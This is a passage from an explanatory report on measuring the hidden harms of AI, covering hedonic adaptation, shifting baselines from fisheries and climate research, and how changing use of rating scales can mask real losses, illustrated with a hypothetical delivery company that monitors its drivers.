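Researchers often suggest that people adapt more easily to a constant condition than to a changing one. The contrast between being laid off and being unemployed loosely fits this, since a dismissal happens once and unemployment brings fresh disappointments. Poverty fits less well, so constancy may help people adapt but isn't enough. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi found that satisfaction still didn't recover when they accounted for how deep each person's poverty was each year, so worsening poverty wasn't hiding adaptation.

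Control may also affect whether people get used to a loss. Most people who are unemployed or poor would change that if they could. But they also lack money or status, and these panel studies can't separate those effects from the effect of control because they didn't measure how much control people felt they had.

The argument that reminders slow adaptation rests mostly on theory. Oswald and Powdthavee summarise a proposal by the psychologists Wilson and Gilbert that people attend to an event, react to it, explain it to themselves and then adapt. If so, anything that keeps demanding attention or resists explanation should hurt for longer. Lorries passing the window every few minutes fit this theory. But widows also face frequent reminders, such as an empty chair at breakfast, and they seem to recover.

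Social comparison has more direct support. In *Unemployment as a social norm* (2003), Clark found that unemployed people in Britain were less distressed when unemployment was more common around them. This suggests that a shared loss is easier to bear, though people in high-unemployment areas may differ in other ways. Comparison can't be the full explanation either. The poverty results barely changed when the researchers replaced the moving poverty line with one fixed at 1992 purchasing power, so the lasting effect doesn't depend on defining poverty by what other people earn.

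None of these four is reliable enough to replace measurement. They are most useful for deciding where to look.

### What this suggests about AI

Everything in this part is inference, since none of these studies involved AI.

Drivers can probably get used to being filmed more easily than to being scored. Distress about a camera may well fade if it records constantly, has no consequences and is easy to forget, and if every colleague has one too. A tiredness score that determines tomorrow's route is more like unemployment, because it changes daily, reminds the driver that someone is judging her and leaves her little control. If complaints about scoring fall as fast as complaints about filming, the company should suspect that drivers have resigned themselves to being scored before assuming that they have adapted.

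The company could apply the panel method to its own drivers, estimating a separate effect for each quarter since a feature arrived. It would need to date each feature separately, because a driver in her third year with a camera may be in her first year with route scoring. A single "time since cameras" variable would mix distress that is fading with distress that has just begun.

Poor information is harder to fit into this research. People can usually date the start of unemployment, widowhood or disability, but someone whose news gets slightly less accurate each year can't date the start of her loss. If she never notices the change, she has no initial distress to fade. If she later discovers that she acted on a false medical claim, she may be very upset for a while, but her distress would measure the effect of the discovery rather than of the years of bad information before it.

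Whether people get used to losing autonomy depends a lot on whether they chose to give it up. Someone who lets a chatbot draft her letters can stop at any time, sees her friends using one too and gets an immediate benefit. All the suggested predictors imply that she will feel little distress, or that it will fade quickly, even if her writing gets steadily worse. A benefits claimant who has to accept an automated decision has no such choice, and each new refusal reminds him of that. His distress is more likely to last, so surveys should be better at detecting harm to him than harm to her. The poverty research gives another reason to keep following him after the agency withdraws the system.

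People also get used to improvements. In *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI*, Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra (2025) argue that users quickly come to expect each new AI capability, so satisfaction lags behind technical progress. They propose that satisfaction follows a logarithmic path. If satisfaction depends on the logarithm of capability, an eightfold increase in capability adds only three times as much satisfaction as a doubling.

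The paper is conceptual, and the curve needs testing. A logarithmic curve also describes diminishing returns, which are not the same as adaptation. Satisfaction with an unchanged system should fall if users adapt to it, but stay level if returns merely diminish. To tell which is happening, a developer could keep some users on one version for a year and ask them to rate it every month. Without such a group, a fall in ratings for an AI search tool might mean that its answers have got worse, or only that users now expect more.

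## Fix the point of comparison before it moves

Researchers could detect a lasting fall in satisfaction in the German and British panels because they already had people's answers from before the fall. Most people who study AI harms have no such record, so they may instead ask users and workers what things used to be like. This is risky, for reasons documented in research on fishing and wildlife.

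Pauly's *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995) describes fisheries scientists who measured losses from the start of their own careers. Suppose one scientist starts work when a bay holds 1,000 tonnes of cod and retires when it holds 700. She reports a loss of 30 per cent. Her successor starts at 700 tonnes, retires at 490 and also reports a loss of 30 per cent. Both reports are accurate for the career they cover, but the bay has lost 51 per cent of its cod since the first scientist started.

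*The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries* (Pauly, 2016), a set of slides for a talk, makes the same point with photographs of anglers and their trophy fish at Key West, Florida, in 1956, the 1980s and 2007. The fish get much smaller, but Pauly's caption for the 1980s reads "They are still happy and proud", so a survey of the anglers' satisfaction might have found no loss.

### Never knowing and forgetting

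The conservation scientist Sarah Papworth and three co-authors distinguish two ways people lose a baseline. In generational amnesia, young people never saw the earlier state and nobody tells them about it. In personal amnesia, people saw the earlier state but now believe that things were always as they are today.

Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) describes a test for both generational and personal amnesia in Cherry Burton, a Yorkshire village. The researchers asked 50 residents to name the village's three most common birds in 2006 and twenty years earlier. Younger and older residents were equally accurate about 2006, but older residents were more accurate about the past, as generational amnesia predicts. Residents who thought bird numbers hadn't changed tended to name the common birds of 2006 when asked about the past, which looks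 like personal amnesia. The evidence is thin because the correct answers for the two dates differed by only one bird, so the results depended largely on whether residents remembered the feral pigeons.

The delivery company needs to know which kind of amnesia its drivers have. If the newer drivers have never worked unwatched, the company can ask the older ones what that was like. But if the older drivers now believe that dispatchers always knew where they were, the company can rely only on records.

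Veneroni and Fernandes (2021), in *Fishers' knowledge detects ecological decay in the Mediterranean Sea*, interviewed 53 trawler fishers on Italy's Adriatic coast about which species had become scarcer. Novices, with up to 20 years at sea, named an average of 2.5 commercial species, fishers with 21 to 40 years named 3.7, and veterans named 5.4. For invertebrates on the seabed, the averages were 0.6, 3.1 and 3.9. Older fishers compared the seabed to a cultivated field, while one novice thought it was naturally a desert.

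A veteran's longer list doesn't prove that a novice's baseline has shifted, because veterans have also had more time to learn the names of species. Experience explained only about 17 per cent of the variation in these lists. The answers about causes are stronger evidence. Nearly half the veterans named the *rapido*, a trawl with iron teeth that dig into the sediment, as the main cause of damage to the seabed. No novice did, perhaps because boats had been using it for decades before most novices started work. If so, a shifted baseline can change what people blame as well as how much loss they report. Similarly, a driver who has never worked without a tiredness score might blame her stress on traffic rather than on the score.

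Bender, Machado and colleagues (2014), in *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, found a steeper pattern among 214 fishers in Brazil. Among those who fished with lines, beginners named 2.0 overexploited species, the middle group 5.5 and the most experienced 10.5. Other evidence partly supports the older fishers' memories. Landing records from 1992 to 2008 show bluefish declining, and divers who counted groupers and parrotfish between 1992 and 2012 saw fewer of both. But neither record reaches back to the 1960s, so that part of the baseline still depends on memory. Fishers say a good day's catch of bluefish was 1,200 kilograms then, compared with 370 at the time of the interviews.

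*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies containing 77 measures of how people of different ages or experience perceive the environment. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures that could be classified. The pattern was most consistent for depleted resources such as fish, appearing in 22 of 23 measures, and less consistent for climate, appearing in 24 of 31.

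Soga and Gaston counted only the direction of each result, so a tiny difference in a small sample counts as much as a large difference in a big one. The studies scored an average of 2.0 out of 5 for quality. Researchers who found no age effect may also not have published their results, especially in fisheries, where they often set out to look for one. Evening out the count would take 46 missing measures in the opposite direction, so publication bias probably doesn't explain the overall direction. But the true pattern may be less regular than the count suggests.

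Older people may also remember the past as better than it was, and most of the studies had no historical data to check their memories against. Soga and Gaston doubt that this had much effect, because nearly all the studies took place where the environment really was getting worse. But people can exaggerate a real decline. The Yorkshire study is more reassuring, because the researchers also asked about birds that had become more common. Older residents were more accurate about wood pigeons, which had increased, so they weren't just assuming that everything had declined.

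No study in the review followed the same population over time. A shifting baseline would produce the gaps between age groups, but those gaps don't show that the baseline shifted.

In *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,018 people about a new district of Harbin, China, and compared their beliefs with official records. Nature in the district had declined and then partly recovered. How long people had known the place predicted their accuracy, but their age did not. In their model, a person who first knew the district ten years later than someone otherwise similar would get about 21 per cent fewer answers right about its earlier state. Even so, some people who had been there during the decline remembered only improvement. Researchers studying AI should therefore record the year each person first used or worked under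 a system, rather than use age as a substitute.

Younger people's gaps in knowledge may be fixable. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) surveyed UK residents about local birds. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), younger people were generally worse at recognising change, but knowledge and personal experience of nature helped to close the gap. The delivery company could show new drivers the old rules and rotas before asking them to judge the current ones.

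### Ways to hold a baseline still

The simplest method is to keep an archive and go back to it. The Key West photographs work well because nobody took them to prove a point about fish. But an archive may record the wrong thing. Official landings of sole and mantis shrimp in Italy rose while, by the fishers' accounts, catches for a given effort fell. Veneroni and Fernandes point out that landings take no account of effort, and a more powerful boat can catch more fish even when fewer are left. Archives can also contain false figures. According to Pauly's slides, over-reporting by China long hid a decline in world catches that began in the late 1980s. The delivery company's complaint files would be similarly misleading if the company had made the complaint form longer in the second year.

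Where nobody kept an archive, researchers can reconstruct the past from old documents and interviews. Veneroni and Fernandes asked fishers for their best day's catch of each species and the year it happened. The answers can suggest a decline even if stocks never changed. Someone who has fished for 40 years has had more chances of a freak catch than someone who has fished for 10, so her best day will tend to be both bigger and longer ago. This can't fully explain the declines found in the Adriatic, since the same method found no significant decline in red mullet. Still, a company that wants to know what work was like before the cameras should ask drivers about an ordinary week rather than their best one.

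A third option is to measure everything against the average of a fixed reference period. This smooths out unusual years, but the result depends heavily on which years the researcher chooses.

All these methods compare the present with the past. A holdout group, such as the depot without cameras, shows what the present would be like without the technology. That is usually the better comparison for judging harm, because other things change too. If the company also raised pay or lost a major customer, the change would affect both depots. But a holdout group doesn't show what life was like before the study began, and its members may leave or start using the technology anyway. A long study therefore needs both kinds of baseline. The size of the holdout group should depend on the smallest harm the study needs to detect.

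### Five years or thirty

Climate scientists have long had to choose reference periods, and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, uses several at once. WMO's *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate* (2021) recommends that weather services recalculate "normal" every ten years from the latest 30 years. Until 2015, as WMO explains elsewhere, the standard 30-year periods did not overlap. The updated periods help users such as electric utilities, which need to know what weather to expect now to forecast demand. To track climate change, WMO keeps 1961–1990 as a fixed reference, and it uses 1850–1900 as the baseline for measuring progress against the Paris Agreement's targets.

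A rolling reference period is a shifting baseline adopted on purpose. In the earlier example, conditions start at 10 and fall by 0.2 points a year, so by year 20 they have fallen by 4 points. A researcher who compares year 20 with the average of the previous 30 years finds a loss of 2.7 points, because those years include some of the decline. A researcher who uses the previous five years finds a loss of 0.6 points, and will find the same loss every year as long as the decline continues.

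Whether the European heatwave of 2003 looks extreme depends on the reference period. That summer, monthly temperatures were up to 5°C above the 1961–1990 average, and more than 15,000 people died in France in the first fifteen days. *Decoding climate anomalies* (Brown, Tarnavsky and Enenkel, 2026) maps August 2003 against several reference periods. It says most decision-makers would probably not see the month as extreme compared with the 2018–2022 average, because those five years were also hot and dry. Compared with a period of about 30 years ending in 2022, it still looks extreme.

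The five-year average fails here because all five years came after much of the warming. A short period can work well if it comes before the change. An AI researcher with only two good years of data from before a system arrived should prefer them to a ten-year period that includes years before and after its arrival.

Short, recent baselines also have proper uses. Brown and colleagues note that a forecaster estimating a drought's effect on crops should leave out the distant past, because better seeds and more fertiliser have since changed yields by more than the weather does. Likewise, last winter is a sensible baseline for deciding how many dispatchers the delivery company needs this winter. But to judge whether the cameras have harmed drivers, the company needs a baseline from before the cameras. The baseline must also fit the people concerned. The temperatures that killed so many in France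 would have been below average for July in Phoenix, Arizona, where people and buildings are adapted to heat.

### A lake that freezes or doesn't

How a researcher presents a change also affects how large it looks. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 799 people. Some saw a graph of a town's winter temperatures, while others saw a chart of whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. Both charts showed equivalent warming trends, but people who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more. Their average rating was 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for the temperature graph, according to Technology Networks' *People Better Understand Climate Change When Shown Stark, Binary Data*.

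The difference was modest, at 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random viewer of the lake chart would give a higher rating than a random viewer of the temperature graph about 61 per cent of the time. Part of the difference may not come from the charts, because in the version with real towns, people in the lake group also read about the loss of activities such as ice skating.

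It is unclear whether the lake chart corrects a bias or adds one, because nobody knows the right score out of 10 for a town's climate impact. The chart does seem to mislead people about timing. In follow-up experiments with 398 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to report a sudden shift, and they agreed more about when it happened, although the underlying trend was gradual. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account of the work, reports that people who saw the lake chart also thought the temperature had risen more. Unlike those scores out of 10, beliefs about the temperature can be checked against the actual rise, and doing this for both groups would show which chart gives the more accurate impression.

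Yes-or-no data are justified when the threshold matters in itself. A skater needs the lake to be frozen, so the number of frozen winters measures her loss better than the average temperature does. Similarly, a driver either can or can't phone her children at lunch without being recorded. But many thresholds are arbitrary. Suppose the unrecorded part of a shift falls steadily from 40 per cent to 20 per cent over ten years. An analyst who asks whether drivers have at least 38 per cent of the shift to themselves will find that privacy collapsed after the first year, while one who picks 22 per cent will find that it lasted until the ninth. Researchers should choose the threshold before they see the data, give a reason for it, and print the continuous curve next to the yes-or-no chart.

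### What to record about AI now

Some baselines for measuring AI's effects are already disappearing. Between February and June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested experienced software developers by randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. METR began repeating the experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers. METR (2026) reports that more developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting "more used to taking an Uber".

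In the repeat, returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits 4 per cent less, though both results are compatible with no effect. METR believes the true gain is probably larger, because the tasks and people missing from the study are those that AI helps most. It had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. The experiment measured speed, but anyone testing for lost skill will face the same problem. The people who depend most on AI will be the least willing to work without it, so a study of volunteers is likely to miss the worst cases.

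School tests also record unaided skill, because pupils sit them under supervision. The 2022 round of PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, is the natural baseline for chatbots, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. But performance had already seen an "unprecedented drop" in that round, according to Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026). *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports that reading performance fell further in most industrialised countries in 2025. Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, lists heavy use of AI as one cause, along with shorter attention spans and a shortage of teachers.

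Anyone using the results in OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* as evidence about AI should compare them with several earlier rounds. A hypothetical country that scored 500 in 2015, 495 in 2018, 475 in 2022 and 470 in 2025 has lost 5 points since 2022 and 30 since 2015. If the early decline of 5 points a round had continued, it would have scored 485 in 2025, so it is 15 points below its old trend. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI, and the whole 15-point shortfall was already present in the 2022 round, before chatbots were widely used.

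Researchers and organisations can still record a good deal. The table lists the most urgent items and what they can no longer get back.

| Baseline | Record now | Hard or impossible to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided skill | Scores, raw answers and time taken on a fixed set of tasks, with AI switched off | How today's users performed before they started, unless old exams or work files survive |
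| Information | Dated copies of news, reference pages, search results and feeds, including as much text as possible from before late 2022 | What each person's feed showed in earlier years; certainty that newer text has a human author |
| Monitoring | What each device records, who looks at it, how long the company keeps it and which decisions it affects | Footage and access logs that the company has overwritten |
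| Feelings and expectations | Survey answers from before anyone announces the system | How people felt at the time, since later memories are a weak substitute |
| The AI system | Its version, its settings and its answers to a fixed set of questions | The behaviour of versions that the developer has withdrawn |

Keeping the raw material matters more than keeping the scores, because researchers in 2036 who doubt how an essay was marked in 2026 can mark it again only if somebody kept it. The test questions should stay secret so that they don't end up in a model's training data or a revision guide. Late 2022 is only a rough boundary between human-written and machine-written text, because programs were already writing some of the web by then. For monitoring, the company should log everything managers are able to see, as well as what they actually look at, since footage that nobody watches this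 year may be used for automatic scoring next year.

### Don't make the past better than it was

A fixed baseline can make a technology look worse than it is if the starting point was unusually good or if researchers record only its good side. Before the cameras, the company's drivers had more privacy, but some may have been blamed for crashes they didn't cause because they had no footage to clear them. Before chatbots, the web had plenty of spam, and some students paid other people to write their essays. A study that measures only privacy, or only the share of text that people wrote themselves, can find losses but no gains. For each item on its list, the company should also measure what was wrong with the old arrangement.

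Researchers who have to rely on memory can use the method from the Yorkshire village and also ask about something that records show has improved. The company knows, for example, that its vans now break down less often. If a driver who says that managers used to be kinder also says that the vans used to be more reliable, the company should trust her less about the managers.

The choice of starting year can also make a change look better or worse. Harbin's river had 79 species of fish in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. The number has nearly doubled since 2000 but is down by about a fifth since the 1970s. Both figures are correct, and a report that gave only one would mislead. For the same reason, the company should average several years from before the cameras and publish the range. If it used only the last year, and that year happened to be free of serious crashes and disputes, the cameras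 would be blamed for later ones that were just ordinary bad luck.

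## Separate changed feelings from changed use of the scale

Suppose the delivery company did survey its drivers before it announced the cameras. On average, they rated their satisfaction with working life at 7 out of 10, and they give the same rating in the third year. The company kept the original answers, so this baseline can't shift. But a satisfaction score has no fixed unit, unlike a weight in kilograms, so a driver can change what she means by a 7.

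The steady 7 could therefore mean that she has adapted and feels as good as she did before the cameras, or that she feels worse but now gives a 7 to feelings she would once have rated lower.

### Two explanations for a flat line

Economists know this problem from the Easterlin paradox, which Richard Easterlin described in 1974. At any given time, richer people are more satisfied with their lives than poorer people, and richer countries more than poorer ones. Yet average satisfaction within a country stays roughly flat through decades of growth, though some economists dispute this. Easterlin explained the flat trend by the hedonic treadmill, in which people's aspirations rise as fast as their incomes, so they feel no better. The rival explanation is that people do feel better but rate their satisfaction more strictly. With a harm from AI, the matching explanations for flat ratings are that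 people's aspirations fell, so they feel no worse, or that they do feel worse but rate their satisfaction more leniently.

Prati and Senik write the two accounts as equations. Let C stand for conditions and b for the baseline, as before. Let h be the satisfaction a person feels, S the score she gives, and f her reporting function, the rule by which she turns a feeling into a score. On the treadmill account,

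S(t) = f( h( C(t), b(t) ) )

and on the rescaling account,

S(t) = f( h( C(t) ), b(t) )

In the first equation, the baseline is inside h, which economists call the utility function, so changing the baseline changes the feeling itself. In the second, feeling depends only on conditions, and the baseline affects only how people grade that feeling.

Scores alone can't distinguish the treadmill account from the rescaling account. Suppose that on the treadmill account, a driver with conditions C and baseline b feels h = 7 + C − b and reports exactly what she feels, so her score is S = 7 + C − b. On the rescaling account, suppose she feels h = C − 3 and grades that feeling against her baseline, so S = h + 10 − b, which also equals 7 + C − b. If conditions fall from 10 to 8 and her baseline falls to match, she reports 7 on either account, but she feels 7 on the first and 5 on the second. Because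 the two formulas for S are the same, collecting more scores wouldn't help tell the accounts apart. Prati and Senik add that both processes may occur at once.

### Correcting scores with memories

Prati and Senik use a second survey question, which asks people how satisfied they were in the past. They then assume that rescaling is the right explanation and work out what people must have felt.

Their method assumes that a person sets the ends of the satisfaction scale at the worst and best lives she thinks possible, then divides the distance between them into equal steps. People seem to use vague scales this way. In a 1988 experiment that Prati and Senik describe, people who matched ages to labels running from "young" to "old" split life expectancy at the time into equal spans of 15 years.

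The ruler can move in two ways:

S = (h − k) / d

Here k is how far the bottom has shifted and d is the ruler's length divided by its original length. If the best possible life improves so that d rises from 1 to 1.1, someone who feels 8 reports 7.3. If the whole ruler shifts up by two steps, she reports 6.

Suppose an American is asked in 1964 how satisfied she was in 1959. Her answer, R, rates her 1959 feeling on the scale as she uses it in 1964. Subtracting R from her score for 1964 gives the change in her feeling, because she gave both scores using the scale in the same way. Subtracting R from the score she gave in 1959 gives the change in how she uses the scale, because both scores rate the same feeling.

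The data can't determine both k and d, so Prati and Senik calculate two versions, one in which the ruler only shifts and one in which it only stretches or shrinks:

Shift: h(t) = S(t) + the sum over all periods of [S(n−1) − R(n) − m]

Stretch: h(t) = S(t) × the product over all periods of [S(n−1) / (R(n) + m)]

The term m corrects for errors in memory. Prati and Senik asked about 1,600 Americans to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to rate from memory how their lives had been at the time of the first survey. The recalled scores were 0.12 lower on average. People's use of the scale should hardly change in two weeks, so Prati and Senik attribute the 0.12 to memory and apply it to every interval. Their printed shift formula adds m, but their tables subtract it, as the definition requires.

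Americans surveyed in 1959–63 rated their lives at 6.59 on average. In 1964–68, people rated their lives of five years earlier at 5.92, which is 0.67 lower. Subtracting 0.12 to account for memory leaves an upward shift of 0.55 in the scale, so the 1964–68 score of 6.81 becomes 7.36 on the 1959–63 scale. Repeating this step up to 2008 gives the first row of the table.

| Place and period | Change in reported score | Corrected change, shift | Corrected change, stretch |
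|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1959–63 to 2004–08 | +0.52 | +6.09 | +10.62 |
| Germany, 2019 to 2020 | +0.08 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| France, 2019 to 2020 | +0.12 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Ukraine, 2018 to 2023 | +0.01 | −2.00 | −1.40 |

The corrected figures put the average American in 2004–08 at 12.7 or 17.2 on the 1959 scale, which ended at 10. Income per person almost tripled over the same period, so happiness rose with income and the paradox disappears. But Prati and Senik doubt that American happiness more than doubled. They call it "implausibly extreme" to assume that nobody adapts, as the corrected series does, or that nobody rescales, as the uncorrected one does. They expect the truth to lie in between.

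For 2020, the first year of the pandemic, the correction turns a small rise into a fall in both Germany and France. The German figure comes from memories collected in 2022, and knowing 2020 as the year of lockdowns may have affected what people recalled. The French survey avoids this problem because people answered it during 2020. Their average ratings of the present and the previous year were both 6.72, so the French fall comes entirely from the 0.12 allowance for memory, which Prati and Senik had estimated from Americans. There is still some sign of a bad year, since the French had rated the present 0.13 to 0.23 points above the past in each of the four years before, but the size of the fall is unknown.

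Ukraine is the closest model for a hidden harm, because its average life rating stayed flat despite the invasion. The average in 2018 was 4.66, but people interviewed in 2023 rated their lives of five years earlier at 6.56. The size of the loss is uncertain, since the two surveys questioned different people and anyone who had fled abroad by 2023 would have been hard to include, but it seems hard to doubt that lives got worse.

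### How far to trust the memories

Over the nine steps of the American series, people rated the past an average of 0.74 points lower than respondents had rated it at the time. Prati and Senik attribute 0.12 of this to memory and the rest to changed use of the scale. If memory accounted for all 0.74, the shift correction would be zero. They still found that satisfaction rose when they tried values of m up to 0.6, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact value of m. But it assumes that people's memory of five years ago is, on average, not much worse than their memory of a fortnight ago.

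As evidence for that, Prati and Senik asked 557 Britons to recall their incomes of one and two years earlier, and found the same average error for both. But people can look up their past incomes. Easterlin suggested that people asked about past satisfaction remember their circumstances and judge how they would feel about them today, rather than recalling the feeling itself. If so, a man who earned less five years ago would "remember" being less satisfied, whatever he felt at the time.

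The error also seems to depend on how people feel when they answer. In *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?*, Prati and Senik (2020) compared about 20,000 Britons' accounts of the past year with scores they had given a year apart. Satisfied people overstated their improvement and dissatisfied people overstated their decline. Among those who scored 6 out of 7, 23 per cent reported an improvement that their scores didn't show, while only 3 per cent reported a decline that their scores didn't show. Prati and Senik attributed these mismatches to errors of memory in 2020, but in 2026 they attributed most of the mismatch to rescaling. Both interpretations fit the data. If the earlier one is right, the correction is probably too large for both fairly contented Americans and unhappy Ukrainians.

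The best evidence for the corrected series is that its changes match events in people's lives more closely. In a British panel of 990 people, events such as a new job or a paid-off debt explained 2.8 per cent of the variation in ordinary score changes, but 10 to 11 per cent of the variation in corrected ones. Easterlin's account predicts the same result, which weakens this evidence. Someone who works out her past feelings from her past circumstances will naturally report changes that match the events.

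The choice between shifting and stretching also matters, especially for rare events. In German data from the 1980s, losing a spouse lowered the ordinary score by 0.60 points. The loss is 0.80 points under the shift formula and 0.04 under the stretch formula. All these estimates are rough because the data include only 70 bereavements, but an investigator who reported only one could make the loss look large or close to zero.

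### Do people with low scores still leave?

Behaviour offers a check that doesn't rely on memory. If a score of 4 still means what it used to, people who give a 4 to their job or marriage should be as likely to leave it as people who gave a 4 thirty years ago were.

The test depends on a link between scores and leaving, which Kaiser and Oswald (2022) found in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, using about 700,000 observations from Britain, Germany and Australia. People who were less satisfied with their home, partner or job in one year were more likely to have left it by the next, and most of the relationships were close to straight lines. In nine of twelve comparisons, which also covered hospital stays, a single satisfaction score predicted the outcome better than a set of economic and social variables. Some of the differences were small. For German house moves,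 the satisfaction score explained 9.1 per cent of the variation and the other variables explained 8.9 per cent.

These estimates pool decades of answers, so they show that scores carry information about feelings, but not that a given score meant the same thing throughout. To test that, an analyst has to split the data by period and compare the results.

The delivery company could do this with resignations. Suppose a driver's chance of quitting within a year is 40 per cent minus 4 percentage points for each point of satisfaction she feels. Before the cameras, drivers who scored 7 had a 12 per cent chance of quitting. If they have adapted and feel 7 again, their chance of quitting is still 12 per cent. If they have rescaled, and their 7 now stands for what they used to call 5.5, it rises to 18 per cent.

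An analyst who checks only whether low scores predict quitting as strongly as before could miss a change in how employees use the scale. If employees shift all their scores by the same amount and the relationship between score and quitting is a straight line, each point still predicts a difference of 4 percentage points in quitting, and only the quitting rate at each score changes. If each point comes to cover a smaller range of feeling, it predicts a smaller difference. The company therefore needs to compare both the quitting rate at each score and the difference per point with their earlier values.

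The test works only if leaving is as easy and as worthwhile as it used to be. If every other carrier has installed cameras by year three, miserable drivers gain nothing by quitting, and the resignation rate may stay at 12 per cent even though they now use the scale differently. Rates of divorce and job-changing can change for similar reasons, such as new laws or a shortage of workers. Comparing resignations with those at the camera-free depot would account for a change in the local job market, but not for drivers' belief that cameras are now unavoidable.

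Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, looks for rescaling in how much life events change reported satisfaction. If Germans' idea of the best possible life has improved, each point on the scale covers a larger difference in wellbeing, so losing a job should lower their score by fewer points than it once did. Between 1991 and 2022, the average effect of five events on reported satisfaction fell by about 35 per cent. The effect of unemployment roughly halved, from 0.6 points to 0.3, and the effects of a new relationship and of moving in together also shrank. The effects of separation and the death of a partner stayed about the same.

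If people's use of the scale had stretched, the measured effects of all five events should have shrunk. Harrison correctly replies that the estimates for the two stable events are imprecise. The range for bereavement at the end of the period runs from a 47 per cent fall to a 72 per cent rise. Unemployment may also have become less painful. And the method can detect only stretching or shrinking, because a scale that shifts without changing length leaves the measured effect of every event the same.

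### A then-test for the drivers

Health researchers faced this problem earlier, when patients with serious conditions reported a surprisingly good quality of life. They usually use the then-test, in which people rate their present state and then re-rate their past state using the scale as they now understand it. In the 1978 study of lottery winners and accident victims, the paralysed people rated their lives before the accident well above the comparison group's ratings. They may have been nostalgic, or they may have come to use the same score for a lower level of happiness.

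Suppose the company runs a then-test in the third year of the cameras. The drivers' average rating was 7 before the cameras and is still 7, but they now rate their earlier working lives at 8.5. On the scale as they use it now, they have lost 1.5 points. Prati and Senik's formulas convert this loss to the scale as they used it originally.

| Assumption | Present feeling, no memory allowance | Present feeling, with m = 0.12 |
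|---|---|---|
| Ruler shifted | 7 + (7 − 8.5) = 5.50 | 5.38 |
| Ruler shrank | 7 × 7 / 8.5 = 5.76 | 5.68 |

The drivers' 7 is worth between 5.4 and 5.8 on the scale they used before the cameras, so they have lost about 1.2 to 1.6 points even though their score hasn't changed. These figures assume that each step on the scale covers the same amount of feeling. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) found experimentally that people's steps are only mildly unequal. When they reanalysed published wellbeing research to allow for steps that unequal, most effects kept their direction, but their relative sizes became unreliable. The company should likewise be more confident that its drivers feel worse than about how much worse they feel.

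A sceptical manager would object that the drivers have adapted and are misremembering, assuming they were happier without the cameras because they dislike the idea of them. The then-test alone can't rule this out. Fairly satisfied people tend to make the opposite error and understate how good the past was, but nobody has measured that bias among people with a grievance.

Suppose drivers at the camera-free depot also scored 7 both times, but now recall the earlier score as 7.4. Then 0.4 points of the gap are unrelated to the cameras, and may come from nostalgia or from some change that affected both depots. The manager still has to explain the remaining 1.1 points.

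The then-test also assumes that the drivers still consider the same things when they rate their working lives. If they used to think mainly about pay and now think mainly about privacy, the 8.5 and the original 7 measure different things. Asking them to rate pay, privacy and colleagues separately at both dates would reduce this problem.

Prati and Senik give practical advice that carries over to a workplace survey:

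- Ask about present satisfaction first and past satisfaction immediately afterwards.
- Match the recall period to the gap between surveys, so that a yearly survey asks about a year ago.
- At least once, ask about two weeks ago, and use the answers to estimate m for the people in the study. The figure of 0.12 comes from the United States, and the same exercise in South Africa gave a bias more than three times as large.

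The company could also ask drivers whether their idea of a 10 has changed. When Prati and Senik asked Americans this question about the previous five years, 42 per cent said their idea of the best possible life had risen and 20 per cent said it had fallen.

An even simpler method is to ask drivers whether they are more or less satisfied than before. *Why you should measure subjective changes* (Kaiser and Prati, 2025) reports that 37 per cent of Britons whose scores hadn't changed in a year said they felt better or worse. Life events explained between 4 and 12 times as much of the variation in these direct answers as in the differences between scores. Asking directly avoids the rating scale, but it relies on memory as much as the then-test does.

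### Vignettes and calibration questions

A driver who joined in the third year has no earlier state to recall, so the then-test doesn't work for her. Anchoring vignettes don't require an earlier state. They are short descriptions of invented people, which respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. Everyone reads the same description, so if two groups rate it differently, researchers assume the groups use the scale differently.

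In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and three co-authors introduced vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people for respondents to rate. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that mattered to them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexico had competitive elections and China did not. Respondents also rated how much say the people in the vignettes had, including a man without clean drinking water who can't vote and believes that nobody in government cares. When the researchers compared respondents' ratings of themselves with their ratings of these people, the order reversed, and the Chinese had less say than the Mexicans. The Chinese respondents had been using "some say" to describe much less influence than the Mexicans were.

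Asking people who have never had much privacy or autonomy to rate how much they have is like asking people to rate their political influence under a government that allows little of it. The company could ask its veterans and its newest drivers to rate the privacy or autonomy of the same invented colleague. If the newcomers consistently give her a higher score, they are probably more lenient graders, and a 7 they give themselves indicates less of either than a veteran's 7.

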